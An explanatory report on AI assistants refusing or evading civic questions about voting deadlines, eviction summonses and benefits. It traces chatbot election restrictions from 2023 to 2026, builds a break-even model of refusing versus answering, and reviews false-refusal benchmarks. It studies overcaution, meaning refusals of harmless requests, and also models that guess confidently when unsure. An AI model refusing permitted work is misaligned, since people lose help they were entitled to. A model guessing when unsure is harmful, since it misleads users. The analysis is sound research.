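# Measuring the harm when AI assistants refuse questions about voting, courts and benefits

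## What overcaution is and how chatbots came to restrict election questions

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs that reply to questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. People increasingly bring them questions about government. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans said in a recent survey that they had used AI to look up election information. Now and then an assistant shows overcaution, which means withholding help that would have been harmless and useful, either by refusing outright or by giving an answer that is evasive or lacks the fact the person needed.

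Suppose a voter in Pennsylvania asks for the last day to register for the general election of November 3, 2026. A tenant in California asks how to respond to an eviction summons. A parent asks how to renew food assistance under SNAP, the federal program that helps low-income households buy groceries. The table gives invented replies to each question.

| Question | Refusal | Evasive answer | Redirect | Full answer |
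|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day to register in Pennsylvania | I can't help with questions about elections. | Deadlines vary by state, so it is wise to register early. | Please check the Pennsylvania Department of State's website. | October 19, 2026. You can register online, by mail or at your county election office. |
| Replying to an eviction summons in California | I can't give legal advice. | Eviction is stressful and every case is different. Consider talking to a lawyer. | The California courts' self-help website explains how to respond. | If someone handed you the papers, you have ten court days to file a written answer. If you file nothing, your landlord can ask for a judgment without a trial. You can request a fee waiver. |
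| Renewing SNAP | I can't advise on government benefits. | Renewal rules differ, so keep your paperwork in order. | Contact your state's SNAP office. | File the renewal form by the 15th of the last month of your benefit period, then do the interview and send the proof the office requests. Filing on time helps you avoid a gap in payments. |

These are civic and procedural questions, meaning factual questions about how to take part in a public process. Refusing any of them would be a false refusal, the refusal of a benign request. Papers that test models for this fault also call it over-refusal. Evasive answers are harder to catch because they contain no words of refusal and may be entirely true, but the tenant who reads one still does not know that a ten-day deadline applies.

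A redirect sends the user to another source, with or without an answer, and is sometimes the best reply available. An assistant that has neither a voter's address nor a current precinct map cannot name the right polling place. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US pro-democracy group States United, points out that sending the voter to the state's lookup tool is then the only responsible reply. The assistant can give a registration deadline, however, because the same date applies throughout the state.

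Advice about candidates differs from information about voting procedure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles and asked Claude for help. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the City Council. No election office publishes a correct answer to that question, and the worry is that a chatbot's answer could influence the vote. Requests to write campaign messages or persuade other voters also raise worries about misuse. A company can decline all of these requests and still answer questions about deadlines, so declining them is not overcaution about civic procedure. In practice, though, a restriction on the whole topic of elections blocks questions about deadlines too.

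### How a refusal comes about

Developers can train a model to decline requests by showing it example requests paired with the replies they prefer, or by rewarding the replies that human raters or another model rank higher. When the preferred reply is often a refusal, the model learns to refuse requests that resemble the examples, rather than checking a list of forbidden subjects. It can therefore mistakenly refuse a question about the deadline for answering a summons because the question resembles a request for a legal opinion.

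Active moderation uses a layer outside the model, such as a word filter or a second model that classifies text, to check the question or the draft reply. If the layer finds restricted material, it blocks the reply and returns a preset message, even when the model could have answered correctly. A company can switch this layer on for one country or one month without retraining the model.

A refusal looks much the same to users whether it comes from the model's training or from a separate moderation layer. When Gemini began to turn away election questions in 2024, it returned a fixed sentence, and TechCrunch found that queries with typos sometimes got through. The limits also arrived country by country. This evidence fits a moderation layer better than a trained habit, but it doesn't prove there was one. The difference matters for measurement because researchers who test a model through the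 developer API may never encounter the layer that ordinary users do, while those who test the consumer product see the refusal but have to guess its cause.

### Election restrictions from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* announced that from early 2024 Google would restrict the election questions answered by Bard, as Gemini was then called, and by its experimental AI search. The stated reason was "an abundance of caution on such an important topic". In the same post, Google promised to keep placing information from state and local election offices at the top of ordinary search results about how and where to vote. The plan therefore depended on the fallback, which is what a user does after a refusal. Users might find the right answer elsewhere, find a wrong one, or give up, and Google was counting on its search page to supply the right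 answer.

WIRED's *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* (2023) documented false election answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Frank Shaw, a company spokesperson, replied that Microsoft was working to give users election information from authoritative sources, and he encouraged users to use their judgment about the results.

In March 2024 Google extended the limits to every country with an election ahead. TechCrunch reported that the change was already live in the United States and had begun to reach India. In Field (2024), *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*, a Google spokesperson presented the change as the plan of the previous December. Google's *Supporting the Elections for European Parliament in 2024* announced the same limits in nearly the same words. Besides caution about accuracy, pressure from the Indian government may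 have influenced Google. Weeks earlier an Indian minister had accused Google of breaking the country's IT rules over a Gemini reply about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Days before the change, the Indian government had told technology firms to get permission before releasing new models.

Google said its block did not cover every election question but gave no examples of permitted ones, 9to5Google noted. MediaPost's *Google Places Further Restrictions On GenAI Products Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2024) listed voting processes among the restricted subjects, along with candidates and results. When CoinGeek looked at how Gemini handled the steps for registering to vote, Gemini gave the same reply as it did about politicians: "I'm still learning how to answer this question", with a suggestion to try Google Search. Registration steps are about as harmless as an election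 question can be. This single observation shows that the limits reached procedure, but systematic audits are needed to show how often this happened.

The restrictions also affected questions about recent history and news. The Decoder reported in 2024 that neither Gemini nor Copilot would confirm that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election. Microsoft said it would send some election questions to search while it improved its AI. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Gemini would not answer questions about the shooting, and Google cited its policy on election-related issues, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. On election day that November, the limits covered both Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results. Gemini's reply, which Fortune (2024) called "friendly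 but unproductive", mentioned the risk of mistakes and again pointed the user to Google Search.

Some chatbots kept their limits on election questions after the 2024 US election. Early in 2025, Copilot still declined to give basic election facts, replying "I'm probably not the best resource for something so important", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft says ChatGPT is not better than Copilot*. TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) reported that Gemini remained restricted in March 2025, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had adjusted their models to take political questions. Google had justified the policy as preparation for the 2024 elections, which does little to explain why it was still in place four months after the US election.

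In the autumn of 2025, Google's AI summaries were answering election questions, and States United was collecting the answers. On or around February 2, 2026, in the middle of the group's second round of tests, the written summaries disappeared. Those from the last days of January had averaged 224.5 words, but many of the later replies consisted of nine words and a list of links. The summaries came back on a few days in February and then disappeared again, while spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects kept theirs throughout. When the researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, the answer listed fewer errors, publishers' concerns and revenue, but a chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence. The change had a benefit, since the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but voters got no guidance on which one to open.

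In June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode, the chat-style version of Google Search, responded to election questions, while default Google Search still showed no AI text for them. Bernard (2026) found this in a quick test, reported in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, and described the omission as Google's old policy, still in place. The States United data suggest instead that the policy lapsed for some months and then returned. By June, Gemini was also answering election questions in countries with an election ahead, which the 2024 rule had been meant to prevent. Late that month, the campaign group Eko put 25 questions about Brazil's October election to four chatbots, including Gemini, and graded their replies, according to Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*.

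Google completed the reversal in its stated policy in September. Richardson (2026), the company's head of trust and safety, announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app, AI Mode and AI Overviews would show polling locations and registration deadlines from official data. The 2024 limits had blocked the same kinds of facts. There is no comparable announcement from Microsoft to cite, and Bernard could find no updated election statement from the company in June. Yet in October, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, analyzed answers to voters' questions from seven products, including Copilot, Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. These four were therefore producing election answers before the midterms of November 3, though the 151,872 answers in the analysis cannot show how often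 each product declined.

Part of the original case for caution had weakened by then. A model that relies on its training data will confidently give last year's deadline, but one that searches the web can find the current one. Anthropic ran more than 600 prompt variations about the midterms to check whether Claude searched the web when it should. The incentives had also changed. Bernard observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics as a fault in their tests for political bias, but doubts that such a refusal is really a sign of bias.

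Some refusals remained. In the last week of October 2026, AI Mode named the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but sent users who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. Google blamed a "technical gap", according to Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. Its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent contests and against historical records for older ones, but neither check covered 2020. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the checking step failed and AI Mode fell back on a redirect. The Gemini app named the 2020 winner, and so did AI Mode when reporters connected from other countries. This supports Molloy's guess, since those answers would be odd if Google had trained the model itself to avoid the subject. But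 as Molloy notes, nobody outside Google can confirm the explanation.

### Why the cost is hard to see

A chatbot's wrong answer is easy to document because anyone can publish a screenshot of it beside the official page. The headlines before the midterms were therefore about errors. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on chatbots that got voting facts wrong. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, covered a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT had said Missouri had a Senate race when it did not.

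A refusal does harm when it leads someone to miss a step they needed to take. A voter never sends in the form, or a tenant never files an answer in court and loses by default. The company's logs may record the refusal, but they don't record what the person does afterward, and someone who never learned of a deadline can't report missing it.

AI Mode's refusal became news within hours. A user posted a screenshot late on a Tuesday night, and by 6:35 the next evening Molloy was getting a normal answer. But the people who spread the story already knew who had won in 2020, and they could change one digit in the question and watch AI Mode answer it. Someone asking for a registration deadline has neither advantage, so a suggestion to try Google Search looks like ordinary software behavior and hardly seems worth posting about.

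Common ways of scoring chatbots add to the problem. In its second round of tests, States United found no factual errors in 402 responses. At least 79 of them were just lists of links, which make no claim that could be wrong. A chatbot that refused every question would also score perfectly on this measure.

None of this shows that the unseen harm is large. If nearly everyone who meets a refusal finds the official page a minute later, the refusal has only delayed them by a minute. Its effect depends on the information barrier (the time, effort or confusion involved in finding out how, when and where to act) and on how many people a slightly higher barrier stops. Political scientists look for such effects in turnout, the share of eligible or registered people who vote. The same number of ballots gives a higher turnout when only registered people are counted. For benefits, researchers measure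 take-up, the share of eligible people who receive the benefit. They report changes in both measures in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 53% is three points.

Wrong answers also do harm, and some send people to the wrong place on the wrong day. Answering does less expected harm than refusing only when the share of correct answers is above a break-even level. That level depends on how the unseen harm from refusals compares with the visible harm from errors. The companies that restricted election questions in 2024 published no estimate of that level with their announcements.

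## When refusing costs more than answering: the decision model

A tenant in California asks a chatbot how long she has to answer an eviction summons. If the chatbot answers, it has probability p of being right. If the answer is wrong and she acts on it, her loss is W. If the chatbot refuses, her loss is R, averaged over the ways her search might go from there. Both losses measure how much worse off she is than if she had received a correct answer.

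An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from answering is (1 − p)W. The expected loss from refusing is R. Answering therefore does less expected harm when

(1 − p)W < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/W.

The break-even accuracy is 1 − R/W, where R is the harm from a refusal and W is the harm from acting on a wrong answer. The chatbot should answer when its chance of being right is above this threshold. If W is five times R, the threshold is 80%. If W is twenty times R, it is 95%, and if W is only twice R, it is 50%.

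Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a lost vote or a lost apartment. But p must be the chance that the chatbot answers that particular question correctly. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered doesn't show whether it should have answered the ones it refused, because those may be harder.

### Opening up the two losses

After a refusal, the tenant looks elsewhere. Let g be the chance that she finds nothing, and M the loss from missing the step altogether. Let e be the chance that she finds a wrong answer somewhere else and acts on it, and T the cost of the time she spends looking. Then

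R = gM + eW + T.

The other loss needs a correction too, because a wrong answer does its full damage only to people who act on it without checking. If u is the share of users who do that, the expected loss from answering falls to (1 − p)uW, and the break-even accuracy becomes

1 − (gM + eW + T) / (uW).

Audits of deployed chatbots can supply p, and studies of what people do after a refusal can supply g, e and u. For now, invented figures show how the formula behaves. W and M are both 100 in this example, since a tenant who misses her deadline can lose by default whether a chatbot misled her or she never learned of the deadline. If 15% of refused users find nothing, 4% act on a wrong answer from elsewhere, and all of them lose one unit of time searching, R is 15 + 4 + 1 = 20. If nobody checks the chatbot's answers, the threshold is 80% again. The table varies how users fare after a refusal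 and how many act on the chatbot's answers without checking them.

| What happens after a refusal | R | Everyone acts unchecked | Half act unchecked | One in five acts unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% find nothing, 1% act on a wrong answer | 5 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 15% find nothing, 4% act on a wrong answer | 20 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 30% find nothing, 9% act on a wrong answer | 40 | 60% | 20% | Any accuracy |

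The threshold falls from 95% to zero, even though W stays the same. (Counting one unit of lost time for each user who checks would raise these figures by at most four percentage points.) The right-hand column does not justify releasing a careless chatbot, because its figures hold only if checking always turns up the truth and people keep checking.

If a missed deadline does the same harm whatever caused it, and lost time matters little, the break-even accuracy in the column where everyone acts without checking is roughly the share of users who would find the right answer on their own. In the middle row that share is 81%, so the chatbot has to be right more than about 81% of the time for answering to do less harm than refusing.

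W can also be larger than M. A person who votes because a chatbot wrongly told her she was eligible may face prosecution, while one who finds no answer and stays home loses only her vote. If W is 300 and M stays at 100, the middle row gives an R of 28 and a threshold of about 91% when nobody checks.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of labeling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in modern notation. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should label an input only when the probability of the most likely label is above 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, that probability must be above 0.8. Since c is the loss from a rejection relative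 to the loss from an error, it is the same quantity as R/W.

Later researchers studied the trade-off without assigning fixed weights to errors and refusals. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, examined how much accuracy a system gains as it gives up coverage, the share of inputs it labels. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the developer picks a target error rate for the labeled inputs, and the method looks for the largest coverage that meets it. This is convenient when people can't agree on the weights, but it leaves out the harm of refusing. For example, the method would have a chatbot turn away half the voters who ask if that were the only way to reach a 2% error target.

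Chow's rule also needs the true probability of being right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. For civic questions, companies could similarly measure a chatbot's accuracy separately for registration deadlines, polling places and court dates, instead of relying on the chatbot's own confidence.

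### Scores that reward guessing

Developers have mostly judged language models by scores that ignore the difference in harm between a refusal and a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should still guess. This scoring treats a refusal as exactly as bad as an error, which puts the break-even accuracy at zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that answer confidently when they are unsure.

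Although that would seem to predict too few refusals rather than too many, a model can habitually guess on obscure facts while a company policy blocks it from answering election questions. Neither the habit nor the policy depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Even without such a policy, models err in both directions. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave more than 30 models documents to answer from, some with deliberate flaws. Some refused over 60% of the answerable questions, while others answered confidently despite critical flaws in the documents.

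*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing the incentive by stating the penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This is the break-even formula expressed in points. A right answer scores 1 point more than an abstention and 1 + L points more than a wrong answer, so a penalty of 4 corresponds to the five-to-one example and its 80% threshold.

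When four leading models of late 2025 were tested this way on 4,326 factual questions, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that abstained every time, which would score zero.

The same experiment shows how accuracy scores discourage caution even where caution is useful. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so it would have looked worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while abstentions rose from 7% to 44%. By the expected-loss formula, abstaining this way is better whenever an error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a refusal.

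Some benchmarks already deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, which sets the break-even accuracy at 50%. At its launch, a model that refused all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth out of 36. Such a model would now score far below the leader. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Even if each error lost four points, it would score about 31, compared with zero for refusing everything.

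Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used a four-point penalty to compare three commercial systems that answer from a customer's documents. One of the systems is made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. All three were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained on 11.1% of questions and Google's on 0.2%. CustomGPT.ai's product still scored no better overall, even though Google's lost points for answering questions that the documents didn't cover. In pilot runs, a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures were abstentions on questions whose answers it had already retrieved.

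Penalties help only if they change what models do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Offering refusal as an option can thus make models refuse nearly every question, whatever the stakes. Training may work better than instructions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found leading models "penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalty for errors, but training with different penalties for wrong answers produced models suited to different levels of risk.

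### Uneven losses, shared errors and partial answers

The average loss from a refusal can obscure large differences between people. Suppose that 80 of 100 tenants can find the court's page in a minute and lose one unit from a refusal, while the other 20 find nothing useful and lose 96. The average R is still 20. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time and everyone trusts it, the average loss from answering is 15, so answering is the better policy on average. But it raises the expected loss for the first group from 1 to 15, while lowering it for the second from 96 to 15. The break-even accuracy is 99% for the first group and 4% for the second.

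The capable searchers are probably also the most likely to check an answer, so they would lose less from a wrong one. People who give up after a refusal may also be the ones who act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. A researcher who multiplies separate averages for checking and for loss can therefore get the total wrong, and should measure the losses group by group. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from input to input, but this only partly helps here, because both kinds of tenant can type the same question.

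Errors can also cluster, because a chatbot may give the same wrong date to everyone who asks, while a court clerk who misremembers a deadline misleads only the people who call that day. Suppose 10,000 voters ask a question and the chance of error is 2%. If the errors are independent, about 200 voters get a wrong answer. If all the voters receive the same answer, there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 are misinformed. The expected number is 200 either way, so the formula gives the same threshold. But the formula is wrong when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Two hundred lost votes scattered across a state will rarely change a result, while 10,000 in one county might, so W should be higher in that case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a related argument that Kleinberg and Raghavan made in 2021, that a scoring rule can look best to each organization that adopts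 it and still lower overall welfare, because everyone who shares it fails together.

Checking one chatbot against another is also less useful when both make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a single model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that some of this agreement may only reflect hard questions, which most models get wrong without influencing one another. Whatever the cause, a second chatbot that repeats the wrong date doesn't help the voter. Forecasting differs from looking up a published deadline, so the size of these correlations may not carry over, but it would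 be unwise to count a voter who consulted only a second chatbot as having checked.

Refusals also cluster, because when a company blocks election questions, every user loses the answer on the same day. One advantage of a shared error is that the company can correct it for everyone at once if someone notices it.

The formula so far compares only a bare refusal with a bare answer. Kalai and colleagues call their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple", and *KGHaluBench* (2026) recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines also explains how to find reliable information. The remedy is to calculate the expected loss of every available reply and choose the lowest. In the middle row of the table, with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the expected loss is 20 for a bare refusal and 10 for a bare answer. A redirect with a link to the right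 court page might cut the share of users who find nothing to 5% and the share who act on a wrong answer to 1%, for an expected loss of 7. An answer with the same link has an expected loss of 5.5, including users' time, if half of them open the link to check.

Adding the redirect also raises the accuracy the chatbot needs for answering to be less harmful. An answer with a link does less harm than a bare refusal when accuracy is above 61%, but it does less harm than the redirect only when accuracy is above 87%.

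### Causing an error and withholding help

The formula treats a missed deadline as equally bad whether a chatbot's error or its silence led to it. Many philosophers would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Quinn's view that people have a stronger right against others harming them than against others letting harm happen, so doing harm is much harder to justify. Scheffler argues that we can't treat one another as responsible agents without giving more weight to what people do than to what they allow.

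The objection is a strong one for chatbots. A tenant who gets the wrong answer "thirty days" stops looking, and she loses her home because of the company's product. After a refusal, she is roughly where she would have been without the chatbot. Answering also exposes the 80 capable searchers to a risk they could easily have avoided, while other people get the benefit. That strengthens the objection, because we don't usually think that helping one person entitles us to endanger another.

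Rachels's pair of cases is a familiar reply, but a weak one. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Most people see no moral difference between the two men. Kagan points out, however, that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in others. Smith and Jones also both want the boy dead, whereas no company wants its users to miss a deadline.

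Giving more weight to harm that a company causes than to harm it allows raises the accuracy an assistant needs before it should answer, but doesn't rule out answering. If caused harm counts k times as much, the break-even accuracy is 1 − R/(kuW), where R is the harm from refusing, W is the harm from a wrong answer that goes unchecked, and u is the share of users who don't check. With R at 20, W at 100 and nobody checking, doubling the weight raises the threshold from 80% to 90%, and a fivefold weight raises it to 96%. If half the users check, the threshold with a double weight returns to 80%. Only an infinite weight would forbid answers at every accuracy short of certainty, and the same standard would also stop court clerks and librarians from answering questions.

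A refusal may also do harm rather than merely allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Foot's example of an actor who does harm by doing nothing when he spoils a performance by failing to turn up. A company that invites questions on every subject, then blocks a correct answer its system has already produced, somewhat resembles the actor, especially if people have come to rely on it. In Bennett's contrasting example, a benefactor cancels a regular payment and a child starves. The benefactor acts, but arguably only allows the death. Philosophers disagree about how to classify both cases. People can also be responsible for harm they only allow, as a parent can be for a child's illiteracy.

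The complaint on behalf of the capable searchers is harder to dismiss, but a link to the official page answers much of it, since they can check the chatbot's answer in about the time they would have lost to a refusal. A company can still decide that harm from its wrong answers counts more than harm from its refusals, but it should be willing to say how much more. With R at 20, W at 100 and nobody checking the answers, refusing a question that the chatbot would get right 97% of the time makes sense only if harm the company causes counts nearly seven times as much as harm it allows.

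## Benchmark tests of false refusal

To estimate the harm of refusals, researchers first need to know how often models refuse benign questions. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that they give to many models and score the same way. Models seldom refuse ordinary questions, so the designers of a false-refusal benchmark write benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then labels each reply as a refusal or an answer. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on benign prompts alone, so designers often add a paired set of harmful prompts that the model should refuse.

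### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts written by hand. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Others ask about historical events, or for public facts such as the address of the White House. The researchers then changed a few words at a time to make 200 unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person.

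Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partially refused another 22%. Outright refusals fell to 14% when the researchers removed Llama 2's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, refusing 6% of the safe prompts outright and complying with only one unsafe prompt.

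Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to alarming words and misses the meaning of the sentence. A few of the refusals concerned public bodies. Llama 2 refused to give the office location of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and GPT-4 refused to give an email address for the National Health Service.

By 2024 some newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used models to write harder ones in bulk. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, including privacy, violence and illegal activity, then rewrote each one as five milder prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and the researchers kept the 80,000 that a majority judged safe. The benchmark also includes a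 hard subset of about 1,000 of these prompts, which at least three leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more safe ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean both refusal rates put the models in the same order. On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the safe prompts and GPT-4o refused 7%. OpenAI cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on these safe prompts from 57% to 13% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

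The correlation describes what developers had achieved by 2024. It doesn't prove that every cut in false refusals must let more harmful requests through, and it has little bearing on plain civic questions. OR-Bench's prompts sit close to the line between benign and harmful, so a developer who moves the line is likely to either refuse more benign requests or answer more harmful ones. A question about the last day to register to vote in Pennsylvania is far from that line because answering it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime, though the answer could be wrong.

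### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to check whether the reply opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's replies to safe prompts, it flagged 13.2% as refusals, while human readers flagged 8.4%. It wrongly flagged one reply because GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about a dead hamster. For Llama 2, the method undercounted refusals, flagging 48% of replies compared with the readers' 60%. It still ranked the models in much the same order as the readers did.

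Human judges also need rules for classifying replies. In XSTest, any direct attempt at an answer counts as full compliance, however inaccurate it is, while a reply that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a separate label for deflecting, which covers replies that open with a disclaimer, a request for context or a pointer to emergency resources but neither decline the request nor begin to fulfill it.

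The table shows three ways of judging the replies a voter might get when asking for Pennsylvania's 2026 registration deadline. The checklist for this example has one item, whether the reply gives the right date.

| Reply | Opening phrases | XSTest's rules | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't help with questions about elections. | Refusal | Full refusal | Fails |
| Deadlines vary by state, so it is wise to register early. | Answer | Probably full compliance | Fails |
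| Please check the Pennsylvania Department of State's website. | Answer | Probably full refusal | Fails |
| October 26, 2026. | Answer | Full compliance | Fails |
| October 19, 2026. | Answer | Full compliance | Passes |

Only the checklist distinguishes the right date from the wrong one. But it scores the redirect no higher than the bare refusal, even though many voters would find the date by following the redirect.

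### How much of the need a reply meets

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, built CarryOnBench, a benchmark that scores models' replies against checklists of useful information. It has 398 queries that look harmful but have a benign purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram, and the purpose is a course in social media marketing. To make the checklists, the researchers had five models answer each query with its purpose stated. Other models then split the harmless answers into separate items of information and removed anything that could be misused. The checklists average 18 items, and a model's score is the share of items that its replies cover.

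Each of 14 models answered the query alone, and then with its purpose stated at the start. The researchers also simulated 5,970 conversations in which the user followed up. In some the user clarified the purpose, while in others the user only complained, reworded the request or said something like "I see". The table gives the scores of six models. Its last column gives two figures for the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. The first counts only the opening reply, and the second counts every reply in the conversations where the user clarified the purpose.

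| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | After clarification | Follow-up without clarification | Harmful reply, before and after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 43% | 4%, 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 75% | 49% | 8%, 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 31% | 18%, 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 49% | 51% | 31% | 9%, 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 29% | 8%, 12% |
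| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 50% | 9%, 65% |

The study's results are much more recent than those from XSTest or OR-Bench, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since it appeared in April 2026. Across the 14 models, the first reply covered between 11% and 38% of the checklist, and stating the purpose raised this to between 25% and 72%, so the models could have provided more information in their first replies.

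Zheng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to models misreading the user's intent, but the checklist probably explains part of it. It lists what someone on a marketing course needs, so a model that answers the literal question about impersonation can miss many items without refusing anything. Mixtral, for example, was hardly overcautious, since it gave a harmful first reply in 39% of conversations, yet it covered only 20% of the checklist.

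When users clarified their purpose later in the conversation, 13 of the 14 models covered more of the checklist than when users stated it at the start. Longer conversations raise the score because it counts items from every reply, and these conversations average four replies. But scores rose by only 5 to 20 percentage points when users followed up without clarifying, compared with 24 to 51 points when they clarified. Explaining the purpose helped most, and complaining about a refusal made the next reply less useful than that model's average.

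If a user can undo a refusal by adding a sentence, she loses only the time it takes to write that sentence. However, the simulated users never give up, and they always have a purpose they haven't yet explained. A tenant who asks how to respond to an eviction summons has already said what she wants, so if the chatbot refuses, she may be able to complain but have nothing more to explain.

### Refusals and the user's background

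Models may also refuse some people more often than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether mentioning a person's race, religion, gender or disability makes a model refuse more often. The prompts were questions about how "a Black person", "a Muslim person" or a member of some other group would classify a piece of text, not messages from users describing themselves.

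The researchers tried 15 such descriptions on 16 small and medium-sized open models. On average, the models refused 1.4% of prompts when asked whether one sentence follows from another, but 14.7% when asked to rate how offensive a text is. They refused 14.7% of prompts that named a Black person, 12.3% of those that named a white person, and 4.2% of those that named an able-bodied person. Refusal rates varied more by model than by description. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%.

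Some of these refusals are defensible, since a model that declines to guess how Black people as a group would rate an insult may be avoiding a stereotype. The results also can't show whether models refuse questions about court dates more often when the user is Black than when the user is white.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that the models it tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. Those models are now old. If current assistants still behaved this way, the average harm from a refusal would be higher than a test with anonymous prompts suggests, because people with less education may also find it harder to get the answer elsewhere.

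### Tests with election and political prompts

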